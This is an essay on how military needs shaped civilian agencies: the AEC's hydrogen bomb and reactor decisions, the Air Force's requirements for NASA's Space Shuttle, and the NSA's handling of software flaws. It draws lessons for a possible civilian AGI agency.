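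The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Several American scientists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, though nobody yet knew how to make one work. A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb.

The General Advisory Committee met at the end of October and advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex stating that the weapon should never be produced. Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex condemning it on ethical grounds and proposing that the US invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed at the 1954 hearing that his annex had opposed the program itself, not only a crash version. Opposing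 counsel also challenged his statement that the committee had been unanimous. Everyone at the meeting had opposed a crash program, but the chemist Glenn Seaborg was abroad and had written that he could not bring himself to oppose one.

The same report recommended greater efforts to make atomic weapons for battlefield use, so the committee was not trying to turn the Commission toward civilian work. Its members thought that a large arsenal of fission bombs would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and that a hydrogen bomb would mostly be useful for killing civilians.

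The commissioners then split. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the program, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed Truman to build the bomb. Truman asked Lilienthal, the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense for advice. On January 31, 1950, after a meeting that lasted about seven minutes by Lilienthal's account, he ordered the work to continue. Lilienthal left the Commission two weeks later, though he had already planned to go.

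Nearly all the important people on both sides were civilians, including President Truman and McMahon, the author of civilian control. This was therefore not a case of the military defeating the civilians. The two sides disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do, and the deciding factor for Truman was reportedly that the Soviets could build the weapon.

The scientists' opposition also weakened once the bomb looked feasible. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and the advisers accepted it at a meeting in Princeton that June. Oppenheimer later called the new approach "technically sweet". The first full test, in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, local time, released 10,400 kilotons, more than 800 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

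The Commission also gave way on a second weapons laboratory. It rejected the idea in late 1951, but in March 1952 the civilian heads of the three armed services took the question to the Defense Secretary, and within months the Commission had approved a laboratory at Livermore, California. Oppenheimer's term as an adviser ended that August. The Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it the following year, partly over his conduct on the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, who had retired from the Army to become the Commission's general manager, sent him the charges.

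### Four expansions and their cost

Between 1949 and 1952, Truman approved four rounds of new plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium. The Joint Chiefs stated how much material they needed, the Commission worked out whether it could supply that much, and the President decided. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the Commission chose sites at Paducah, Kentucky, and on the Savannah River in South Carolina, and later added one at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Commission's *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress*, which covers 1950, describes every existing plant as running at full capacity. The Commission's contractors employed about 50,000 people at the end of 1947 and 136,000 at the end of 1952, including 39,000 at Savannah River.

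The breakdown of spending can be calculated from the official history's financial appendix. Fiscal years ran from July to June, so the Army was still in charge for the first half of fiscal 1947.

| Fiscal year | Nuclear materials and weapons | New plants and other construction | Reactors, science and medicine | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | $167 million (53%) | $59 million (19%) | $25 million (8%) | $318 million |
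| 1948 | $141 million (30%) | $134 million (29%) | $53 million (12%) | $463 million |
| 1949 | $203 million (32%) | $256 million (40%) | $61 million (10%) | $632 million |
| 1950 | $281 million (42%) | $256 million (38%) | $78 million (12%) | $671 million |
| 1951 | $352 million (37%) | $459 million (48%) | $96 million (10%) | $954 million |
| 1952 | $508 million (29%) | $1,082 million (61%) | $124 million (7%) | $1,766 million |

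(The rest went mainly to administration and to the towns that the Commission owned. The accounting categories changed over time, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the others.)

The share of the Commission's spending that went to materials and weapons fell in 1951 and 1952, while the arms buildup was accelerating, because the Commission was spending so much on plants that would produce material later. Materials, weapons and construction together made up 73% of spending in 1949, 80% in 1950, 85% in 1951 and 90% in 1952. These totals overstate the weapons share somewhat, since some of the construction was for research.

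The last spending column overstates the civilian share, because most reactor development was for submarines and aircraft. Excluding reactors, spending on the physical sciences, biology and medicine grew from $41 million in 1949 to $59 million in 1952, but its share of the total fell from 6.5% to 3.4%.

### Isotopes, accelerators and power reactors

The Commission's most popular civilian product was radioactive isotopes, forms of ordinary elements that give off radiation. Doctors used them to treat cancer, and biologists used them to follow chemicals through plants and animals. The law required the Commission to give research and medicine preference when distributing isotopes, and it made tens of thousands of shipments from its Oak Ridge reactor in Tennessee in the first decade. At Berkeley, Melvin Calvin used carbon-14 to work out how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and won a Nobel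 Prize in 1961.

Isotope production took little away from weapons, because reactors make isotopes in small amounts alongside other work. Particle physics also did well. Hewlett and Duncan note that in 1947 many university scientists doubted that the Commission wanted to open its laboratories to them. But it later built some of the world's most powerful accelerators, including the Bevatron at Berkeley, where physicists discovered the antiproton in 1955. Congress funded physics partly because physicists had built the bomb, so the weapons work probably helped physicists more than it hurt them.

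Electricity generation is the clearest case of military work displacing civilian work. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, found that the country devoted virtually all its atomic energy resources to defense between 1946 and 1952, and that the shortage of uranium ruled out civilian power reactors. Reactors for the Navy and Air Force took up so much of the budget, staff and laboratory space that the Commission used the name "civilian power program" for all its other reactor projects. In 1954 none of these other projects looked likely to produce significant civilian power within a decade.

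The first large American nuclear power station also came from a military project. When the Eisenhower administration decided that a reactor for an aircraft carrier would cost too much, the Commission removed the design's naval features and used it for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor staff ran the project. A Pittsburgh utility offered a site and a turbine, agreed to operate the station and helped pay for the reactor. Critics questioned building a full-size plant that had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price. Shippingport started operating in 1957, and its pressurized-water design, which the Navy also used in submarines, became the world's most common type of power reactor.

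In terms of the two-task model, military and civilian work competed when they needed the same uranium and engineers, but helped each other once the Navy had a working reactor. The Navy's early lead may also have shut out designs better suited to power stations, though nobody knows how those designs would have performed.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and gave them access to some of the secret information they needed, but the government still owned the fuel. Democrats in Congress feared that private utilities would profit from technology that taxpayers had paid for, and the bill passed only after one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. The Commission then invited companies to build demonstration plants, which created what Holl and colleagues call the "Shippingport dilemma": more help from the Commission made each plant more of a government project, but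 with less help the companies might not build at all.

President Johnson announced cuts in uranium and plutonium production in 1964. By the late 1960s the military needed less new material, and utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. Enrichment plants built for the arms race increasingly made fuel for power stations, so their mission drifted away from weapons.

### Promoting and regulating reactors

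The 1954 Act gave the Commission the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build reactors and deciding whether those reactors were safe enough to license.

The Enrico Fermi plant near Detroit was one of the first tests of whether the Commission could judge safety impartially. The plant was a breeder reactor, which makes more fissionable material than it uses. In 1956 the Commission's safety advisers reported that there was too little evidence that the plant could operate safely at its planned site. The Commission withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit. Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the Commission. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. No significant radiation escaped. The Commission's handling of the report was a good reason to doubt its impartiality, although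 the accident does not prove that the permit was wrong.

Courts and Congress lost patience with this arrangement in the early 1970s. In the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had largely evaded a new law requiring agencies to consider environmental damage. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own engineers disputed its rules for cooling a reactor after a major pipe break.

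Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 1975, and nearly everything else went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. This separated regulation from promotion but kept weapons work in the same agency as civilian energy research. The Act also required a study of whether to move the weapons work to the Defense Department, and the study recommended leaving it where it was.

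The Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power is a useful comparison, though it differs from the conflict between civilian and military work. Regulation got its own agency after outsiders could show judges and voters specific safety decisions that looked wrong. Showing that civilian research had lost out to weapons was much harder, because the losses were mostly discoveries or power stations that never existed, and secrecy hid much of the rest.

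### The weapons complex since 1975

The weapons laboratories and plants moved to the new Department of Energy in 1977. Fehner and Holl's official history, *Department of Energy 1977-1994*, calls atomic energy the department's "second tradition", alongside the energy programs it took over from other agencies. In 2000, after alleged espionage at Los Alamos, Congress placed the weapons work under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department.

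The NNSA also builds naval reactors and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For fiscal year 2025, the Energy Department requested about $51 billion, including about $25 billion (49%) for the NNSA. Nearly $20 billion, or 39% of the total, was for weapons. The department requested $8.6 billion for its Office of Science, the main federal funder of physics research. For 2026, it requested about $30 billion for the NNSA, more than half of the total, and proposed cutting the Office of Science to about $7 billion. The 2026 NNSA figure includes money from a separate budget bill.

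The Department of Energy spends more on nuclear defense than on any other purpose. Weapons still take up a much smaller share of the budget than they did under the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1950s. This is partly because the department has taken on other work, so the smaller share doesn't show that weapons spending has fallen.

### What civilian control decided

Civilians kept physical custody of US nuclear weapons for only a few years. Truman refused the armed forces' request for custody in 1948, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred the nuclear cores of nine bombs to the Air Force. Hewlett and Duncan call this "a break in civilian custody". From the Eisenhower years onward, the military held nearly every weapon in the stockpile, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on the website The President and the Bomb. The military still needed the President's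 authority to use the weapons, given either directly or by prior delegation.

Civilian control of the decision to use the bomb has therefore lasted much longer than civilian custody. The President also commands the armed forces, so this control did not depend on a civilian agency making the bombs.

There is less evidence that the Commission's civilian status limited the number or power of weapons. The commissioners voted against a crash hydrogen bomb program, but the President overruled them. They resisted a second weapons laboratory, then approved one. The stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 800 in 1952 and peaked at more than 31,000 in 1967, when the AEC was still making them. An Army-run program might have built even more, but the production decisions offer little evidence of this because the President made them based on military requirements.

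Civilian status probably mattered more for science. The law required the Commission to support research and distribute isotopes, and an Army bureau might have given both less attention. Even this is uncertain, because the Navy funded basic physics generously in the same years.

The best evidence on what helped civilian work comes from comparing the Commission's earlier and later years. Nuclear power made little progress until the mid-1950s and grew quickly in the 1960s. In between, Congress ended the government monopoly on reactors, uranium became plentiful and the Korean War ended. These changes overlapped, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Civilian leadership cannot explain the difference, since civilians ran the Commission throughout.

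A civilian AGI agency would have one advantage over the AEC, because AI already has a large commercial market, while the AEC's main product had a single customer. That advantage would shrink if Congress gave the agency a monopoly like the one in the 1946 Act, because companies and universities would need its permission to do their own work.

The agency would also have to ration chips, much as the Commission rationed uranium. The 1946 Act required the Commission to supply independent researchers "to the maximum extent practicable", after allowing for its own needs. Suppose an AGI agency with 1 million chips followed a similar rule. In a quiet year the military might take 400,000, leaving 600,000 for everyone else. In a crisis it might take 900,000, and civilian work would shrink by five-sixths without any change in the agency's leadership or stated purpose. A law reserving 300,000 chips for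 civilian users would prevent this, unless Congress repealed it during the crisis.

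## How Air Force requirements shaped the Space Shuttle

The armed forces can shape what a civilian agency builds even if the agency keeps its own mission, staff and budget. The Space Act of 1958 left military space work to the Defense Department and gave NASA the rest. But when NASA designed the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft that carried American astronauts from 1981 to 2011, it accepted a size, lifting capacity and wing design that suited the Air Force.

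### Why NASA needed the Air Force

After the moon landings, NASA wanted space stations and a flight to Mars, with a shuttle to carry crews and supplies. President Nixon rejected most of this as too expensive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in its *Report Volume I*, explained that the Shuttle was then the only human spaceflight program NASA could hope to start, but needed a new justification because there would be no station to supply. NASA justified it on economic grounds, arguing that one reusable vehicle would launch nearly all of the country's satellites and that frequent flights would make each launch cheap.

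The economic case for the Shuttle depended on military customers. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, analysts in the early 1970s expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 35% of future launches. Under a fairly cautious forecast, the Shuttle would fly 566 times between 1978 and 1990. Spread over those flights, its estimated development cost of $5.15 billion came to $9.1 million each. Without the military's 35%, there would be 368 flights, and the development cost would rise to $14 million each. For comparison, NASA promised to operate the Shuttle for $7.7 million a flight.

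NASA also needed political support for the Shuttle. In July 1970 the Shuttle and the space station narrowly survived votes in both houses of Congress, and critics suspected that the Shuttle was a first step toward Mars. An Air Force endorsement would help NASA answer them. That December the Senate voted 50 to 26 against cutting the money. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) attributes this result to both NASA's efforts to win Air Force support and its decision to postpone the station, so it is hard to say how much those efforts achieved alone.

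The Air Force had much less at stake. The government had canceled both Air Force projects for putting military astronauts in orbit, the second in June 1969, but the Air Force was content to launch uncrewed satellites on rockets such as the Titan III. Grant Hansen, the assistant Air Force secretary who led its side of the talks, said in 1970, "We don't consider the Shuttle important enough to set money aside for it." Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans, a former NASA deputy administrator, told Congress that he could not call the Shuttle "an essential military requirement", though he expected to recommend it if the studies went well.

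### The three requirements

NASA and the Air Force set up a joint committee in February 1970. They agreed that NASA would manage the Shuttle's development and that the program would be mostly unclassified. At a meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, in January 1971, NASA accepted everything the Air Force wanted.

| | NASA's own need | Air Force request | Agreed in January 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payload bay** | 15 feet wide, for space station modules | 60 feet long, for spy satellites | 15 by 60 feet |
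| **Payload** | 25,000 pounds to a station | 40,000 pounds to a polar orbit | 40,000 pounds to a polar orbit, or 65,000 pounds due east |
| **Sideways range on re-entry** | 250 to 400 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles |

The Air Force wanted a long payload bay because a spy satellite is essentially a telescope, and longer telescopes take sharper pictures. Its next satellite, nicknamed Big Bird, was 40 feet long and weighed nearly 30,000 pounds. The one after that, Kennan, ended up 64 feet long, though its designers had not yet decided its size in 1970.

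The two weights are for the same vehicle. The Earth's surface at Cape Canaveral moves east at about 410 meters per second. A rocket launched east keeps that speed, so it can lift more than one launched toward a pole. NASA found that it could meet the Air Force's figure by removing the jet engines it had planned to use for landing.

In late 1970 Max Faget, who had designed the Mercury capsule and led engineering at NASA's Houston center, suggested narrowing the shuttle's payload bay to 12 feet, since NASA did not need 15 and the Air Force seemed to care mostly about length. Three days later an Air Force major replied that the service still required a bay 15 feet wide and 60 feet long.

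### Where the 1,100 nautical miles came from

Much of the Soviet Union lay near or above the Arctic Circle, so American spy satellites flew over the poles. Rockets could not safely reach those orbits from Florida because they would pass over populated areas or Cuba. The Air Force instead launched the satellites south over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and it wanted the Shuttle to take off from Vandenberg, circle the Earth once and land back there.

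The plane of an orbit stays nearly fixed relative to the stars while the Earth turns beneath it. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, or 22.5 degrees during a 90-minute orbit. One degree of longitude spans 60 nautical miles at the equator and less farther north, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At Vandenberg, about 34.6 degrees north, the base would therefore have moved east by:

22.5 × 60 × cos(34.6°) ≈ 1,110 nautical miles

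The shortest distance d from the base to the Shuttle's path is slightly less. Since sin d = cos(34.6°) × sin(22.5°), d is 18.4 degrees of arc, or about 1,100 nautical miles (2,040 km). The Shuttle would have to glide that far, a little more than the distance from Los Angeles to Dallas.

The Air Force had three reasons for wanting to land after one orbit. First, it wanted reconnaissance photographs sooner. Its satellites sent film back to Earth in capsules, and in August 1968 the photographs showing Soviet troops massing to invade Czechoslovakia reached Washington after the invasion. A Shuttle could bring back film less than an hour old. Second, Air Force planners hoped to seize a Soviet satellite and land before anyone noticed it was missing. Third, a crew in trouble after a polar launch from Vandenberg would need somewhere to land, and Leroy Day, a NASA manager, said that with Faget's design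 they would end up in the water.

The film-based reason for the requirement was obsolete before the Shuttle flew. The Kennan satellite, which first flew in December 1976, used electronic sensors and radioed its pictures to the ground. The Shuttle first launched in April 1981, with wings that could still meet the requirement.

### Wings, heat and money

Faget had proposed a Shuttle with short, straight wings. It would fall through the upper atmosphere nose-high, and its broad underside would push a shock wave ahead of it that carried away most of the heat. At about 40,000 feet it would dive to pick up speed, then fly to a runway like an ordinary airplane. This design could reach only about 230 nautical miles to either side of its path, though simple changes would have met NASA's needs.

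To reach a base far to one side, a returning spacecraft banks so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. How far it can go depends mostly on the ratio of lift to drag, which was about 0.5 for the straight-winged design and 1.7 for one with delta wings, large triangles running along much of the body. The range the Air Force required therefore favored delta wings. Heppenheimer explains that these needed more heat shielding because they had more surface to cover and because the long glide heated it more intensely and for longer. The extra shielding made the Shuttle heavier and more expensive.

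The silica tiles that covered much of the Shuttle caused trouble for years. A historian whom the Board cites blamed them for one year of a three-year delay before the first flight. But two of the four companies studying designs in 1969 planned to use tiles on straight-winged versions, so the Air Force's range requirement can explain only some of the trouble.

The price of the large bay is easier to find. In December 1971 NASA gave the White House estimates for five sizes, which Heppenheimer reproduces:

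| Payload bay | Payload | Development cost | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 30 feet | 30,000 pounds | $4.7 billion | $6.6 million |
| 12 × 40 feet | 30,000 pounds | $4.9 billion | $7.0 million |
| 14 × 45 feet | 45,000 pounds | $5.0 billion | $7.5 million |
| 14 × 50 feet | 65,000 pounds | $5.2 billion | $7.6 million |
| 15 × 60 feet | 65,000 pounds | $5.5 billion | $7.7 million |

The largest Shuttle design was projected to cost 17% more to develop than the smallest, but to launch a full load for about $118 a pound instead of $220. These savings depended on the Shuttle flying full and often. By 1985 a flight cost more than $140 million, nearly seven times the promised figure after adjusting for inflation. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, though NASA had forecast 50. NASA had also expected to prepare a returned Shuttle for its next flight in 10 working days,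 but by the end of 1985 this took an average of 67 days.

### What the Columbia board found

The Shuttle *Columbia* broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged the front of a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to decisions made more than 30 years earlier. It wrote that a Shuttle meant to be "all things to all people" carried greater risks than one with more realistic goals. It also called the design "inherently vulnerable" and blamed policy and technological compromises made when the government approved it in 1972.

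The Air Force was responsible for only part of this. The Board described large payloads and long sideways range as conflicting with low development and operating costs. The White House budget office insisted on low development costs, and in May 1971 it told NASA to expect no more than $5 billion over five years, which ended hopes for a fully reusable Shuttle. NASA later chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, and a faulty joint in one of them destroyed the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA also left out a crew escape system because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than earlier spacecraft. In the Board's view, the greatest compromise was NASA's own promise that the Shuttle could fly often and almost on demand.

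*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reproduces the Board's statement of organizational causes, which lists the "original compromises" alongside later budget limits, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine. Nobody built a simpler Shuttle, so the Board could not measure how much safer it would have been.

### How much NASA wanted the same things

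NASA's leaders wanted a wide bay themselves, because they hoped to build a space station from modules about 14 feet across. In October 1971 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, assured Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard that NASA's needs had mainly determined the bay's width and that the Air Force's had probably determined its length.

Packard was uneasy about the Air Force's demands. According to Fletcher's memo, he thought the range requirement might be artificial and said it could easily be changed. Fletcher kept this to himself while bargaining with the budget office. In December, Nixon accepted the budget office's plan to build a Shuttle with a 10-by-30-foot bay and keep the Titan III for the largest satellites. This would have freed NASA from the Air Force's length requirement, but Fletcher fought the plan. He offered a 14-by-45-foot bay as a compromise, and on January 3, 1972,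 George Shultz, the budget director, approved the full 15-by-60-foot bay.

Some of Fletcher's arguments rested on civilian needs. NASA told the budget office that most of its planetary missions needed a bay longer than 40 feet, and that station modules and supplies would weigh more than 40,000 pounds. But Charles Donlan, who was running the Shuttle program, recalled that NASA also pointed to missions the Air Force said it needed. By then civilian and military needs were hard to separate, because a Shuttle that didn't carry the military's satellites would have been harder to justify economically.

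The delta wing also had supporters who cared little about landing after one orbit. Alfred Draper, an engineer at an Air Force laboratory, disliked Faget's plan because it put the Shuttle into a stall and then a dive, both of which pilots consider dangerous. He also argued that delta wings would handle better near the speed of sound. Draper worked for the Air Force, which wanted the range, but delta wings also had the support of Donlan, who did not work for it. When NASA reconsidered straight wings in December 1971 to save money, Donlan ruled them out. He said that delta wings would keep the Shuttle stable at all speeds, make heating easier to predict, and give crews more chances to land in an emergency. He expected the sides of a delta-winged Shuttle to reach 600 to 800°F, compared with 900 to 1,300°F for a straight-winged one, although the underside would have to withstand the longer glide.

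The range requirement therefore probably settled the choice of wing in 1971, but NASA might have chosen the same wing later without it. The length of the payload bay is a stronger example of military influence, though NASA passed up a chance to avoid that requirement too.

### What the military did with the Shuttle

The Air Force helped keep the Shuttle program alive. Under President Carter, the budget office and Vice President Walter Mondale, who had led attempts to cut the Shuttle's funding as a senator, tried to cut the program. The Air Force successfully argued that the country needed four Shuttles. In return, according to NASA (2006), military missions got priority. In 1979 the White House decided to continue the program partly because it needed the Shuttle to launch satellites that would check Soviet compliance with an arms treaty.

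The Air Force paid for some of the equipment and facilities that supported the Shuttle. It developed an upper stage to push satellites into higher orbits, and NASA bought copies for its own missions. The Air Force also took on the launch site at Vandenberg, where it had to build a launch pad, a control center, a longer runway and storage for four spare fuel tanks in case a war closed the Panama Canal. *A Second Launch Site for the Shuttle* (1978), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the cost at about $1 billion and called the need for the site questionable. By October 1981 the estimate had passed $2.5 billion and the opening date had slipped by more than two years, according to *The Cape, Chapter I, Section 3*, an official Air Force history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Space Activity at Vandenberg to Be Cut Back* gave the final cost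 as $3.3 billion.

No Shuttle ever took off from Vandenberg. The Air Force had planned the first launch for July 1986, but *Challenger* exploded that January. In July, Air Force Secretary Edward Aldridge, who had a seat on that first flight, announced that the launch site would go into caretaker status. He expected the delay to save $1 billion over five years. The Air Force began mothballing the site in 1988. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988) warned that reopening it would cost more with each passing year, and recommended that the Air Force plan for reopening if it wanted to keep the site for the Shuttle. In June 2026 the base demolished the old towers to make room for SpaceX (Vandenberg Space Force Base, 2026).

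The Shuttle never launched from Vandenberg, the only site from which it could have reached polar orbit, so it never flew the mission that had set its cross-range, the distance it could glide to either side of its orbital path. The cross-range still gave NASA more opportunities to bring crews home to Florida.

After *Challenger*, the Defense Department decided to use the Shuttle only for the few future satellites that needed it and to launch the rest on ordinary rockets. It ordered Delta 2, Atlas 2 and Titan 4 rockets to carry them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Slick 6*. About 10 of the Shuttle's 135 flights (7%) were mainly for the Defense Department, far below the 35% share that had helped justify the Shuttle.

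NASA's mission didn't drift. The Shuttle launched civilian telescopes and planetary probes and carried most of the heavy parts of the International Space Station. Of the four signs of drift, only the requirements moved toward the military, while most of the flights, budget and access stayed civilian.

### Why a customer that pays little can set requirements

The Air Force paid nothing toward developing or building the Shuttle itself. Its influence came from having a good alternative, the Titan III, when NASA had none. It could also offer things NASA could not buy, such as satellites to launch and favorable testimony to Congress.

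Suppose NASA's leaders valued an approved Shuttle at $10 billion and thought that Air Force support would raise the chance of approval from 30% to 80%. Without that support, the program was worth 0.3 × 10 = $3 billion to them on average. With it, they would come out ahead as long as the requirements reduced the Shuttle's value by less than $6.25 billion, because 0.8 × (10 − 6.25) is also 3. The Air Force could therefore have asked for a great deal before NASA was better off without its support. It also had little reason to drop a requirement of doubtful value, since NASA would pay for it.

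A civilian AGI agency could be in the same position if it needed the Pentagon's backing to get through Congress. Some military requests would do civilians little harm, because engineers can adapt a copy of a trained model for one customer and leave the original unchanged. Requests about the shared model, such as which data to train it on or what to optimize it for, would matter more. They would also be harder to reverse, much as Donlan warned that NASA could not practically start with a small payload bay and enlarge it later.

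The agency could protect itself by charging for each requirement. NASA estimated that a shuttle with a 15-by-60-foot bay and a 65,000-pound payload would cost $600 million more to develop than one with a 12-by-40-foot bay and a 30,000-pound payload. If the Air Force had received a bill for its share of the difference, Packard might have acted on his doubts.

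## Attack and defense inside signals intelligence agencies

NASA and the Air Force bargained as separate organizations, but in a signals intelligence agency, which collects foreign communications and other electronic signals, the competing missions share a director, a budget and often the same engineers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign systems and also protects the American military's networks. Britain's GCHQ has the same two jobs. When these agencies find a new software flaw, they can exploit it or help fix it, but seldom both. An AGI program under such an agency would face the same choice.

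### Why one agency does both jobs

Breaking systems and protecting them require much the same knowledge. A person who designs a cipher has to know how codebreakers would attack it, and the best way to test a network is to have skilled hackers try to break in. OODA Loop, a security news site, explains that combining the two jobs had few drawbacks during the Cold War because the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment. The NSA could exploit a weakness in a Soviet cipher machine for years without endangering any American, since no American used it.

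Governments, companies and criminals now buy the same products. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a popular office router. Its analysts could use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email, but a foreign agency that found it could read an American hospital's. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the company will send a fix to all its customers, including the ministry. Officials call the competing government interests in such knowledge "equities", and the main question is usually whether to exploit a software flaw or have it fixed.

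The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year, and that a typical flaw stays usable for about seven years. At that discovery rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within seven years is 1 − 0.943⁷, or about 34%.

### How the equities process works

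Before 2010, the NSA's director alone decided which flaws to report. The government then created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies review "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. But Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the rules required, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Officials revealed the process in 2014 while denying a news report that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic.

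The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how each choice would affect their own work. If they cannot agree, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board includes the Defense Department, the CIA, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce.

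If the board votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the manufacturer. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision a year later, or almost immediately if an agency learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw. The board can also compromise, for example by warning only selected organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The charter makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. On the defensive side, the board considers how many people use the product, how likely rivals are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the intelligence the flaw could provide, and also considers relations with companies and allies. The charter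 has no formula for weighing these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to estimate such risks because other firms build its code into medical devices and banking machines.

Agencies can exclude flaws from review if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government on similar terms, but they must tell the board's chair how many they excluded. A civil liberties lawyer whom Dark Reading quoted in 2017 objected that such agreements are reportedly very common among sellers of flaws. An agency that wanted to avoid a vote could therefore buy a flaw instead of looking for one. Another exception helps defenders by letting security researchers skip the review if they plan to disclose a flaw quickly.

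The National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), a nonprofit that supports the NSA's museum, notes that the NSA must also submit any reported flaw in a government-made product it has certified. This requirement prevents the agency from quietly exploiting a product it has told other agencies to trust.

Congress wrote only the reporting requirements into law, so a president could rewrite the rest. The statute, available on GovInfo, requires intelligence agencies to notify the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days of significantly changing how they decide which flaws to submit for review. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration changing the default to keeping flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them.

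### What the published numbers show

The first official figures appear in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process. It was reviewing 29 of them for the first time and had kept the other 10 secret in earlier years. The law also requires the government to report how many are known to have been patched, but the intelligence agencies reported that they do not collect that number.

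The appendix omits how many flaws the government kept. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true of new flaws in 2023, the 29 disclosures came from about 32 submissions, and the government kept about 3. The table shows how large the stockpile would become if the government kept that many every year and each flaw lasted seven years.

| Share of new flaws disclosed | New flaws reviewed | Kept each year | Eventual stockpile |
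|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 3 | 23 |
| 75% | 39 | 10 | 68 |
| 50% | 58 | 29 | 203 |

The first two rows fit Healey's estimate that the NSA held only dozens of flaws. He had "moderate" confidence in that estimate when he presented it at a hacker conference, Fortune (2016) reported. Daniel had also dismissed the idea of "vast stockpiles" in 2014, according to IBTimes UK.

The 10 older flaws make it harder to believe that the 90% figure applies to new flaws. If 2023 was a typical year, the government must have kept at least 10 new flaws to replace those 10, so it disclosed at most 29 of 39 new flaws, or 74%. But it could have been clearing out an old collection that year, or the 90% could include flaws that it first kept and later disclosed. None of these figures covers flaws that skipped the review.

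### Dual_EC and WannaCry

The equities process covers flaws that the government discovers, but the NSA may also have planted one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets American civilian encryption standards in consultation with the NSA. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC, a method the NSA had promoted for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The next year, two Microsoft engineers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output and decrypt messages.

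In September 2013, news organizations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated the agency had tried to weaken encryption standards. That month, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it later withdrew the method. The NSA has never confirmed that it held the secret number. In 2015 its research director, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to drop support for Dual_EC "regrettable".

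Others can also exploit a weakness of this kind. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that intruders had replaced one of the Dual_EC constants in Juniper's software, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

Theft exposed the NSA's stockpile of software flaws on a larger scale. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Healey pointed out in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that some of them worked on equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet that protected American companies and critical infrastructure. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years.

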